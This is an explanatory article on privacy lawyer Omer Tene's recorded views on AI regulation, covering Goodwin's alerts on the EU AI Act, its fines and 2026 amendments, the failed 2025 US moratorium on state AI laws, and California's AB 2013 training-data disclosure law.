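# Omer Tene on AI Regulation and AI Governance

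## Who Omer Tene is and where his views on AI are recorded

Omer Tene is a privacy lawyer and a partner in the Boston office of the law firm Goodwin Procter. He advises companies on data protection, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 he has spoken and written about the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI systems and models, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. He is also named on Goodwin's notices about state AI laws in the United States and the attempt in Congress to block them. He also covers AI governance, which consists of the policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation controls its own use of AI.

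Tene came to AI from privacy law. In October 2025, on a panel that the privacy software company DataGrail published as *Staying Ahead of AI and Global Privacy Regulations*, he introduced himself as a privacy lawyer who had also become an AI lawyer almost three years earlier. That was at about the time ChatGPT was released, in November 2022, although he had already given a talk on the draft AI Act in May of that year.

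### From law professor to law firm partner

Tene studied law at Tel Aviv University and New York University and earned an MBA at INSEAD, the French business school. According to his Goodwin biography, he first worked on mergers and acquisitions at a New York firm, moved to another firm's Paris office, and later became an associate professor at the College of Management School of Law in Israel. He also ran a consultancy while teaching. An older profile from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), *Omer Tene*, says he advised the Israeli government, its data protection authority, and Fortune 100 companies.

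He was also rapporteur for the 30-year review of the OECD Privacy Guidelines, writing up the experts' discussions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the guidelines in 1980. They are a short set of nonbinding principles on collecting and using personal data, and they influenced later statutes. His scholarship around the time of the review dealt largely with big data. *Big Data for All* (2013), written with Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, argued that companies should give people usable access to their own data and disclose the criteria behind decisions about them.

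Tene then became vice president and chief knowledge officer of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), where he ran research, publications, programming and external affairs. The IAPP, a not-for-profit founded in 2000, is the main professional body for people who do privacy work and has more than 70,000 members in 100 countries. It trains and certifies them, holds conferences and publishes their opinion pieces, but describes itself as neutral on policy. The IAPP's *Resources* now cover AI governance and cybersecurity law as well as privacy. In *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections*, a member of its board says many privacy teams have broadened their work in the same way.

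By October 2021 Tene was at Goodwin. The firm presents him as an authority on AI, but it describes none of the representative client work it lists for him as an AI matter. The list looks old, since one entry is helping companies prepare for a Chinese privacy law that took effect in November 2021. He is still connected to the IAPP as a senior fellow, and it remains the main outlet for work published under his name.

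### What a client alert is for

Much of the AI material that carries Tene's name consists of client alerts, short notices in which a law firm tells clients about a legal change and what to do about it. Goodwin's (2025) alert on California's training-data law is typical. It covers who must comply, what they must publish, the practical difficulties and the next steps, then lists three lawyers to contact. A disclaimer at the end states that the text may count as advertising and is not legal advice.

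Readers of such a notice want to know whether a law applies to them and by what date they must act. An opinion on whether the legislature chose well helps little with either question. A firm probably also has its own reasons to avoid judging a law's merits. It may represent companies on different sides of a rule, and a published attack on a statute can embarrass a lawyer who later has to rely on it. Goodwin's alerts mostly attribute any criticism they include to others. The California alert attributes complaints to industry groups, and the firm's July 2025 alert on the failed federal moratorium attributes objections to senators and governors.

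Tene described the job in similar terms on the DataGrail panel. He argued that lawyers are there to help a client use a beneficial tool responsibly and safely. A client who sees no benefit in the tool, he said, should not use it and doesn't need a lawyer. He does sometimes judge a law himself. On the same panel he called the AI Act heavily bureaucratic, and in a jointly signed article on face recognition he proposed a new legal exemption.

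Three legal terms recur throughout this writing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, in force since 2018. It requires a legal ground for every use of that data, gives people rights over it, and applies to many companies outside Europe that serve customers there. An impact assessment is a written review, made before or during use, of the risks that a data use or AI system poses to people. The GDPR requires one when those risks are likely to be high. Preemption means that federal law overrides US state law. In June 2025, for example, Goodwin warned that the moratorium on state AI rules then before Congress would preempt California's AI laws if it passed.

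### The record by date

Goodwin, the IAPP and Stanford CIS each keep a list of Tene's articles and talks. The following record on AI comes from those lists and the published items.

| Date | Item | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Panel on the GDPR's rule on automated decisions | Tene as a speaker |
| May 2022 | Conference talk on the progress of the AI Act | Tene as a speaker |
| January 2023 | IAPP column on the year ahead in privacy | Tene alone |
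| September 2023 | Law360 article on the AI Act | Tene and Gretchen Scott |
| February 2024 | Goodwin article on the coming AI Act | Published by the firm |
| April 2024 | Podcast on privacy and AI | Tene as guest |
| June 2025 | Goodwin alert on California's training-data law | Tene and two colleagues as contacts |
| July 2025 | Goodwin alert on the federal moratorium | Tene and two colleagues as contacts |
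| 2025 | IAPP conference session on the AI Act | Tene as a speaker |
| October 2025 | DataGrail panel on AI and privacy rules | Tene as one of three panellists |
| Probably late 2025 | IAPP opinion piece on face recognition | Tene and Lars Oleson |
| January 2026 | IAPP audio interview on digital policy | Tene, with Jedidiah Bracy asking |
| 2026 | IAPP conference session on managing AI vendors | Tene as a speaker |
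| July 2026 | Goodwin webinar on state AI laws | Tene and three other speakers |

This is a small record for a lawyer with his reputation, and much of it consists of titles. The profile *Omer Tene* from ITIF, the think tank whose data centre hosted the 2021 panel, gives the panel's subject as Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes about people with no human involved, but includes none of his answers. The 2022 talk is recorded as a line in Goodwin's biography, and the two conference sessions, *EU AI Act Comprehensive* and *The Essential AI Vendor Management Playbook*, are entries in the IAPP's profile *Omer Tene*. Goodwin's (2024) notice of the podcast is one sentence long. Goodwin's *State AI Laws Are Coming Fast and Furious* (2026) advertises the July 2026 webinar as covering which laws apply to a business and what a defensible compliance programme looks like,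 with Tene, his partner Gabe Maldoff and in-house lawyers at WHOOP and New Balance as speakers.

Stanford CIS lists press quotations from Tene on TikTok, workplace liability, contact tracing during the pandemic, and the enforcement of privacy law in California and Europe, but none on AI regulation.

### Which words are his

Only two items in the table give Tene's own words on AI in writing, at some length and without a co-author. One is the January 2023 column *Crystal ball privacy in 2023: US states, kids and AI*, which the IAPP and Goodwin both list as his alone. The other is the panel that DataGrail scheduled for 21 October 2025, according to its press release (DataGrail, 2025).

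Tene told the panel's audience that "all lawyers are now AI lawyers", because there is hardly any AI law as such outside the AI Act, and the law of torts, discrimination, product liability, intellectual property and privacy already covers AI. When a client asks him what to do about AI, he therefore asks what the company is using it for. If programmers use it to write code, the questions are about copyright and about open-source material getting into the company's own software. A tool that transcribes meetings can fall under state wiretapping laws that require consent to recording, and it creates records that may have to be handed over in litigation. If the company uses AI in personnel work, it matters whether the software helps with performance reviews or with hiring and firing decisions. If personal data is involved, he looks at the company's contracts with its customers and vendors.

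He then sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories. College admissions and chatbots for children were red and called for a lawyer and a full risk assessment. Preparing a presentation was green if it raised no personal data or copyright issues. Work in an enterprise version that protects users' inputs was also green. Uses in between might require a company policy or an initial risk review. Tene said he had not finished working out the categories and would publish them with Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a fellow panellist. No such article appears in the IAPP's or Stanford's lists.

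These remarks were unscripted and looser than his prose. For example, he recalled a report from "MIT or IBM" that only 15% of some kind of AI deployment works. The transcript is also rough, with his first name sometimes appearing as "OER" or "Amer". It is good evidence of his argument but less reliable for his exact wording.

The IAPP published the January 2026 interview, the natural place to look for Tene's latest views, as a recording with a short introduction and no transcript. Bracy's introduction, in *A look ahead at digital policy in 2026 with Omer Tene*, lists the subjects: geopolitical change, US state activity on privacy and AI, children's privacy and safety, and digital reform in the EU. The firm's notice of 9 January, Goodwin's *A Look Ahead at Digital Policy in 2026 With Omer Tene* (2026), repeats that introduction almost word for word, including the praise, so the two count as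 one testimonial. These written texts show which subjects Tene discussed, but none of his positions on them.

Tene co-wrote two of the articles. One is the Law360 piece on the AI Act, which he wrote with his law partner Gretchen Scott and which reflects both their views. Goodwin's biography of Tene dates it 23 September 2023, but Goodwin's notice announcing it, *EU Act Will Have Sweeping Implications For AI Use* (2023), is dated 8 September, so the earlier date is more likely.

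The other joint article is *Recognize this? A spectrum of biometric identification*, which Tene wrote with Lars Oleson, chief executive of Xailient, and the IAPP published. Here Tene does argue for what the law should be. He and Oleson object that biometric privacy laws treat a doorbell that recognizes one household much like a system that can pick a stranger out of millions. They propose a safe harbour, or exemption, for systems that match only consenting people, within a group of 100 or fewer, on the device itself and with no link to other systems. The last condition matters most, since they concede that someone could identify people by combining the device's limited data with other databases. Oleson has a business interest in the proposal, because Xailient develops on-device vision software.

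A sole credit to Tene on Stanford CIS does not establish that he wrote a piece alone. Stanford reproduces the opening of the article above with the credit "By Omer Tene" and does not mention Oleson. The first-person opening, about a dog that knows its owner, does not settle which of the two men is writing. Stanford also gives Tene sole credit for two 2025 alerts, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* and *California's AB 2013*. Goodwin published both without a byline and listed three contacts under each: Tene; Bethany Withers, who chairs the firm's AI practice; and Reema Moussa, an associate. Stanford's credit makes it likely that Tene had a leading part in them, but it is safer to describe them as Goodwin alerts with Tene among the contacts.

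Pieces that Goodwin publishes in its own name need more caution as evidence of Tene's views. The California alert refers readers to earlier pieces that "we've covered", including *The EU AI Act Is (Almost) Here*, which Goodwin lists under 14 February 2024. The "we" is the firm, so the reference does not show that Tene helped write any of them. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), Goodwin's longer survey of US law, credits only "Goodwin lawyers". Goodwin published it in June 2026, a month before Tene spoke at the firm's webinar on the same state laws, and he may well have contributed to it. But it names no individual author, so its opinions can only be attributed to Goodwin.

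## The EU AI Act: Tene's reading and how it has held up

The main explanation of the EU AI Act with Tene's name on it is a client alert that Goodwin published after the European Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024. It lists Tene, fellow partner Gretchen Scott and associate Rachel Thurbon as contacts. The alert covers what the Act regulates, where and when it applies, and how large the fines are, but has little on what a company must do. Goodwin had covered that a month earlier in an article with no named author.

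### What the Act regulates

The Act's risk levels apply to AI systems. Goodwin quotes the official definition: a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Inference is the key element, because under recital 12 in the preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a program that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system. The Act therefore covers a program that learns from past records which employees are likely to resign, but not a payroll formula.

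Goodwin's own paraphrase of the definition is less exact. It includes software built with "statistical" methods, but the recital names only machine learning and approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge. It also refers to a "human-defined objective", while the definition allows for implicit objectives too. The paraphrase resembles the European Commission's 2021 proposal and is probably left over from it.

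Goodwin's February 2024 article, *The EU AI Act Is (Almost) Here*, explains the Act's risk levels. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and systems that exploit vulnerable people. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, or because its intended use is on a list that includes education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most other systems face only light duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot.

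The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, protect their cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Most of these duties do not apply to free open-source models without systemic risk.

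Goodwin calls general-purpose AI a "risk category" of its own, which is a simplification because the rules for general-purpose models and the risk levels can apply to the same product. If a vendor builds a recruitment tool on a large language model, the model's developer must follow the general-purpose rules and the vendor must follow the high-risk rules.

### The American bank

Goodwin illustrates the Act's reach with a multinational bank headquartered in the United States. The bank licenses an AI system from an American company to help assess its staff around the world, and it hosts, controls and uses the system itself. The Act covers the system because the bank intends to apply the resulting performance scores to staff in the EU.

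The February article gives a three-step method for taking the example further than the alert does. A company identifies its role, then the system's risk level, and then the duties that apply to that combination.

The bank is the deployer, the party that uses an AI system professionally. The American company is the provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Goodwin warns that a company may become a provider, with a much longer list of duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it in certain ways.

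The system is high-risk because employment is on the list of uses presumed to be high-risk. A company can rebut that presumption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, although regulators may review its assessment. The rebuttal would probably fail here, because the exception in Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly covers performance at work.

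As a deployer, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, make sure its input data suit the system's purpose, and monitor how the system performs. The provider must manage risks and quality throughout the system's life, use good data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements, and attach the CE mark, which declares compliance. Article 26 also requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, a duty that matters to this bank but that neither Goodwin text mentions.

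### The fines

The alert reports the maximum fines correctly. For most companies the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, while for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) it is the lower of the two. The table applies Article 99 to a large company and an SME, using the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

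| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Maximum at €2 billion turnover | Maximum for an SME at €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €1.4 million |
| Most other duties, including those of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |

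If the bank had an annual turnover of €2 billion and neglected its duties as a deployer, it could be fined at most €60 million. Without the rule for SMEs, the company with an annual turnover of €20 million could be fined €35 million for a banned practice. Actual fines may be much lower than these limits, since regulators must consider the harm done, the company's intent and cooperation, and any fines it has already received for the same conduct.

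In 2026 the EU gave part of this relief to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition. The lower figure now applies to them too, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of €3 million for neglecting its high-risk duties, down from €15 million, but still risks €35 million for a banned practice.

### From "many" deployments to a "small slice"

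Within six months, Goodwin sharply lowered its estimate of how many companies the Act would burden. Its *Primer on the EU AI Act* (August 2023) described "many AI deployments" as high-risk and listed chatbots and generative AI as minimal or low risk. By February 2024, the firm expected the Act to mainly burden "a small slice of businesses" and had moved generative AI into the general-purpose category.

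Changes in the draft explain the new treatment of generative AI. In August 2023 the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, were still negotiating. Goodwin relied on the Parliament's version, which had special rules for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It also required developers of generative AI to follow EU law in training and to make the output identifiable as AI-made. Goodwin described these rules in the primer, so it already presented generative AI as regulated. The final text replaced foundation models with general-purpose AI models and added the stricter tier for systemic risk.

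Redrafting explains less of the change in the high-risk estimate. The final text narrows the high-risk category by letting companies rebut the presumption of high risk, but the Parliament's 2023 draft had already limited the category to listed uses that posed a significant risk of harm. Both versions listed education and employment. Part of the difference is probably one of emphasis, since many deployments can be high-risk even if most businesses have none.

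Goodwin gave no count in either text, and "small slice" describes providers better than deployers. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants may be deploying a high-risk system even if it has never developed software.

In a joint Law360 article that Goodwin announced in September 2023, Scott and Tene described the draft Act as a "comprehensive framework" that was nearing adoption just as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had drawn public attention to AI policy. The headline referred to "sweeping implications" for the use of AI, but five months later the firm advised that most businesses would see no major changes.

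### Product safety and product liability

In his January 2023 column for the IAPP, Tene wrote that the draft Act addressed AI as "a product liability issue governed by certification schemes and regulatory oversight". This description mixes two branches of law. Product safety law sets duties that manufacturers must meet before selling a product, and public authorities enforce those duties. Product liability law lets people claim compensation after a defective product harms them.

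The Act is mainly product safety law. Recital 9 ties its high-risk rules to the EU's common system for product marketing, accreditation and market surveillance, and leaves compensation claims under the 1985 product liability directive unaffected. Tene's reference to certification and oversight fits a safety regime, so he probably chose the wrong label rather than misunderstood the law. Goodwin used the same label in its August 2023 primer, which says the Act "builds on" Europe's product liability laws.

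The difference matters to the people a system affects. Suppose the bank's tool wrongly gives an employee in France a low score and she loses her bonus. A regulator may be able to fine the bank or the provider, but the Act gives her no right to damages. She would have to rely on employment, discrimination or data protection law. Product liability law would not help her much, because it mainly covers injury and property damage.

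The two branches are still connected. In 2024 the EU adopted a new product liability directive that expressly covers software. It requires courts to presume a defect when a claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help someone win a liability case.

Tene's mention of certification also needs qualifying. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the codes for outside assessment bodies cover only biometric systems among the listed high-risk uses. The provider of a tool for rating staff, for example, assesses its own compliance.

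### Systems already in use

The March 2024 alert is least reliable on existing AI systems. Goodwin wrote that, unless the Act banned them, systems deployed before its main date would not have to comply until someone made "substantial modifications". Article 111 has no exemption that broad. The law firm CMS explains that it has separate rules for components of large-scale IT systems, other high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

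The exemption Goodwin had in mind applies only to high-risk systems. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act covers existing high-risk systems only after "significant changes in their designs". Even without such changes, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A company that relied on the alert could have made a costly mistake by assuming that an old customer-service chatbot was exempt. Chatbots are usually not high-risk, so this exemption does not cover them, and the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of existing systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video had only four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the rule on marking their output.

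The alert was broadly right about high-risk systems in the private sector, and the EU has since widened the exemption. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus applies it to a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling more units after it as long as the design stays the same.

The bank may not qualify, however. Under the recital, the count starts when a provider first places the model on the EU market or puts it into service there. That may never have happened with a tool that an American company licenses to an American bank and that the bank runs in the United States, even though its scores reach staff in Europe.

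### The comparison with the GDPR

Goodwin's March 2024 alert compared the Act with the GDPR for its reach beyond Europe and its steep fines. The 2023 primer had suggested that the Act could exceed the GDPR on both counts. This is only partly right for fines, because the GDPR's 4% maximum falls between the Act's maximums of 7% for banned practices and 3% for neglecting high-risk duties.

The comparison holds up well on legal reach. Outside the EU, the GDPR mainly covers companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The AI Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when their system's output is used in the EU. An American company whose software predicts faults in a German factory's machines could fall under the AI Act without handling any personal data.

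The exact limit is uncertain. Goodwin refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, as does the Act's preamble, but Article 2 requires only that the output "is used in the Union". Read literally, the article could cover a provider whose customer sends results to Europe without the provider's knowledge. Goodwin noted in 2023 that this wording was open to interpretation and expected regulators to clarify it.

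It is unclear whether other countries will copy the Act, which the primer's subtitle called "An Emerging Global Standard". When companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules as their own, lawyers call it the Brussels effect. In Law360's *'Brussels Effect' Of EU's AI Act Is Uncertain, Legal Pros Say*, lawyers who advise international clients pointed to vague terms and uncertainty about the fines. In April 2026 lawyers at Skadden noted that the United Kingdom had loosened its restrictions on automated decisions while the EU kept a stricter approach. The firm advised businesses working across borders to plan for "regulatory fragmentation, not convergence".

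So far the evidence supports the doubters. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the EU has postponed the Act's central duties. Even if the doubters are right about the Act's influence, the American bank still has the same legal obligations. In his 2023 column, Tene wrote that policymakers had taken "starkly different approaches" and did not predict a global standard. He contrasted the EU's prescriptive draft with Canada's more principles-based bill and a voluntary risk framework in the United States.

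### Where the Act stands in late 2026

Goodwin's 2024 timetable is now partly out of date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans and rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The EU then adopted the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply. The table compares the dates implied by Goodwin's 2024 texts with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

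| Rules | Date under Goodwin's 2024 timetable | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some existing systems |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
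| Listed high-risk uses, including employment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to when standards became available. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the Skadden lawyers pointed out that these let companies plan.

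The amendments also made some of Goodwin's other advice out of date. In February 2024 the firm told clients they would have to ensure that staff working with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Companies now have a weaker duty to take measures that support AI literacy. Machinery has largely moved from the AI Act to its own sector's law, where equivalent AI requirements are due by August 2028.

Supervision, by contrast, has become stronger. Goodwin's March 2024 alert described the AI Office, a body within the Commission, as monitoring general-purpose AI models. With some exceptions, the office now also has sole authority over AI systems built on those models if the same corporate group developed both, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. If a company resists an investigation or ignores a decision, the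 office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

Enforcement of the bans and the rules on transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the companies' names and any penalties, and national governments must report their fines to the Commission each year. The American bank's main duties as a deployer do not apply until December 2027, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the amendments as a general pause in regulation.

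Tene's opinion of these reforms is unclear because his January 2026 interview about them has no published transcript. His closest recorded comment, made a month before the Commission proposed the amendments, was that the Act is heavily bureaucratic. This suggests some sympathy for simpler rules, but not necessarily for postponing the high-risk duties.

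## US proposals: the federal moratorium and California's training-data law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so states have written most of the country's AI rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Goodwin published alerts on the moratorium in May and July of that year, and between them an alert on AB 2013, a California law on AI training data that the moratorium would have blocked. None of the three alerts has a byline, but all list Tene as a contact.

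### From House passage to the 99–1 vote

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The IAPP reported that the vote was 215 to 214. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), Goodwin told clients that the ban would override laws that five states (Utah, Illinois, Colorado, California and New York) had already passed, and that it would also affect over 1,000 bills still before state legislatures.

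The package was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, so Republicans needed no Democratic votes. But many Republicans opposed the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting artists' voices and images from AI copies, then negotiated a compromise with him. The compromise shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted more state laws. It also specified that states would risk only their share of $500 million in new funding, according to Goodwin's July alert (2025). Blackburn then withdrew her support,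 and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

That count overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the moratorium, promised to keep working for federal preemption.

The July alert describes the House version as a ban on "new" state laws, but the House text would also have stopped states from enforcing existing ones, as the May alert correctly noted.

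### Which state laws would have survived

The House text exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law" if they treated AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions". A state ban on racial discrimination in hiring would probably have been exempt, because it applies equally to AI software and to a simple scoring formula. AB 2013 would not have been, because it covers only generative AI. A privacy law that covers all personal data but adds special rules for automated decisions would have been harder to classify. It is also unclear what ordinary software is comparable to a general-purpose chatbot.

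Goodwin predicted that the exemption would lead to disputes over interpretation and probably to lawsuits. Supporters saw the exemption as a safeguard. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could still enforce consumer protection laws that did not target AI specifically. Tene said on the DataGrail panel that October that existing law on torts, discrimination and privacy covers AI, which suggests that much of the law governing AI would have survived the moratorium.

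The Senate compromise protected state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name or likeness without consent, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state law requiring chatbot companies to check users' ages might have qualified as a child-safety law but still failed this test because the checks cost too much. Goodwin said the new wording created legal uncertainty and reported that critics called it vague.

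### The Byrd Rule

The Byrd Rule keeps general policy out of reconciliation bills. A senator can object to a provision whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim, and the provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In May, Goodwin warned that critics might use the rule against the moratorium because the moratorium was mainly regulatory.

The warning was reasonable for the House version, which simply told states not to regulate. Cruz tied the ban to broadband money to get around the Byrd Rule, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that the new version complied.

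### The Tenth Amendment

Goodwin also expected states to challenge the moratorium under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The Supreme Court has derived from it a rule against commandeering, under which Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not order a state to make laws or carry out a federal programme.

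The closest precedent is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred states from authorising sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to legalise it. The Supreme Court struck down the federal ban, reasoning that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. The moratorium looks vulnerable for the same reason, since it was also a prohibition directed at states.

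*Murphy* also offered a possible defence of the moratorium. The Court said Congress can override state law if it uses one of its constitutional powers and the provision is best read as regulating private parties. Its example was a 1978 law that forbids states to regulate airline prices and routes. The law addresses the states, but its effect is to give airlines a federal right to set their own. Supporters could have argued that the moratorium gave AI companies a similar right to operate free of AI-specific state rules. The House had also limited the ban to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", which Congress has the power to regulate.

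Goodwin expected states to sue, citing broad bipartisan opposition among them. The firm was probably right, but the states might well have lost. Their opposition made a lawsuit more likely but did not strengthen the constitutional argument.

Unlike the House version, the Senate version let a state refuse the condition and give up the money. The Supreme Court allows such conditions if they relate to the purpose of the funding and are not coercive, as Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) explains in discussing a later attempt. Split evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which is hardly coercive. The compromise would therefore have been easier to defend in court than the House version, but a large state could have ignored it and lost little money.

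### Goodwin's advice and the supporters' case

In May Goodwin told companies to keep checking their AI systems against state laws in force or about to take effect, including AB 2013, while watching Congress. It added that businesses might need to consider scaling back their state-specific measures until the matter was settled, but did not recommend doing so. By July its advice was firmer, and it told companies to prepare for "a wave of new state AI laws", such as the Texas act due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

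The July alert described the dispute as a conflict between "the desire for federal consistency" and "the need for agile, local responses" to harm from AI. The wording leans slightly towards the states, since it calls consistency a desire and local action a need. The alert attributes the stronger objections to others, including the argument that a ten-year freeze was premature for such an uncertain technology. Goodwin does not say whether Congress should have passed the moratorium.

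Neither alert explains the supporters' case in detail. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that differing state laws hurt small businesses most because they can least afford lawyers, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. At a House hearing, another Chamber official said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Obernolte added that state legislators grow attached to their own laws and then resist a federal one, which he said had happened with privacy.

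Conflicting rules are a real concern, but the evidence for the size of the problem is weak. Many of the thousand bills would never have become law, and the Chamber's evidence on costs was a survey of what business owners expected. The comparison with Europe also weakens the case for the moratorium, because the EU limited its members' freedom by adopting a single law, while the moratorium would have restricted the states without setting any federal rules. Blackburn similarly said there should be no moratorium until Congress had passed its own protections.

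### What California's AB 2013 requires

Companies were being told to prepare for laws such as AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any person, company or government agency that develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, whether or not users pay. Before releasing the system or a substantial update, the developer must post a summary of the training data on its website.

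Goodwin (2025) pointed out that retraining a model or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) can count as substantial modification. The law could therefore apply to many businesses that build products on another company's model, as well as to OpenAI or Google. It also covers systems released since 1 January 2022, four years before it took effect. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

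The summary must cover 12 topics, which Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out. Among other things, the developer must state:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, which may be a range
- whether the data include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent
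- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by software

Goodwin twice describes this as "detailed information", but the statute requires a "high-level summary", which is much less demanding. For example, a developer may have to name a source of images, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of every picture.

### "Data" and copyright

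Goodwin also notes in the alert that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether datasets include data "protected by copyright", although US copyright protects creative expression, not data points. A newspaper can own its article about the weather, but nobody can own the fact that it was 20 degrees in Boston on a certain day. Goodwin concludes that the law must be using "data" broadly to mean any item used in training, including whole creative works. Stanford reposted this passage under Tene's name, so the point may well be his.

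The reading is convincing because the question about copyright would make little sense if "data" meant only facts. US copyright does not protect facts, though it can protect an original selection or arrangement of them. Under this reading, a developer also cannot leave novels or photographs out of its summary by claiming that they are not data.

### Trade secrets and enforcement

Goodwin warned that describing a dataset and how a developer processed it could reveal trade secrets, and cited the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, as sharing that concern. It advised companies to involve lawyers early and structure their disclosures to limit the risk. Goodwin also said that some developers might be unable in practice to check licences or personal data in datasets they had obtained from others. It did not say whether the law might be unconstitutional.

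Crowell & Moring went further six months later in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), noting that the law has no exemption for trade secrets and that forced disclosure might violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation.

Goodwin's alert calls 1 January 2026 the "enforcement date" but names no enforcer or penalty. The statute doesn't specify either, as Crowell & Moring pointed out. A legislative analysis had identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce the statute, and the state's Justice Department has since requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the new duty.

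### Compliance and the xAI lawsuit

The first disclosures have been general. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says it began collecting the data around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses similarly broad categories. An illustrator would learn little from either disclosure about whether a model was trained on a particular drawing. Both disclosures come from large developers, so they don't show how well smaller companies have complied.

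On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. California answers that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

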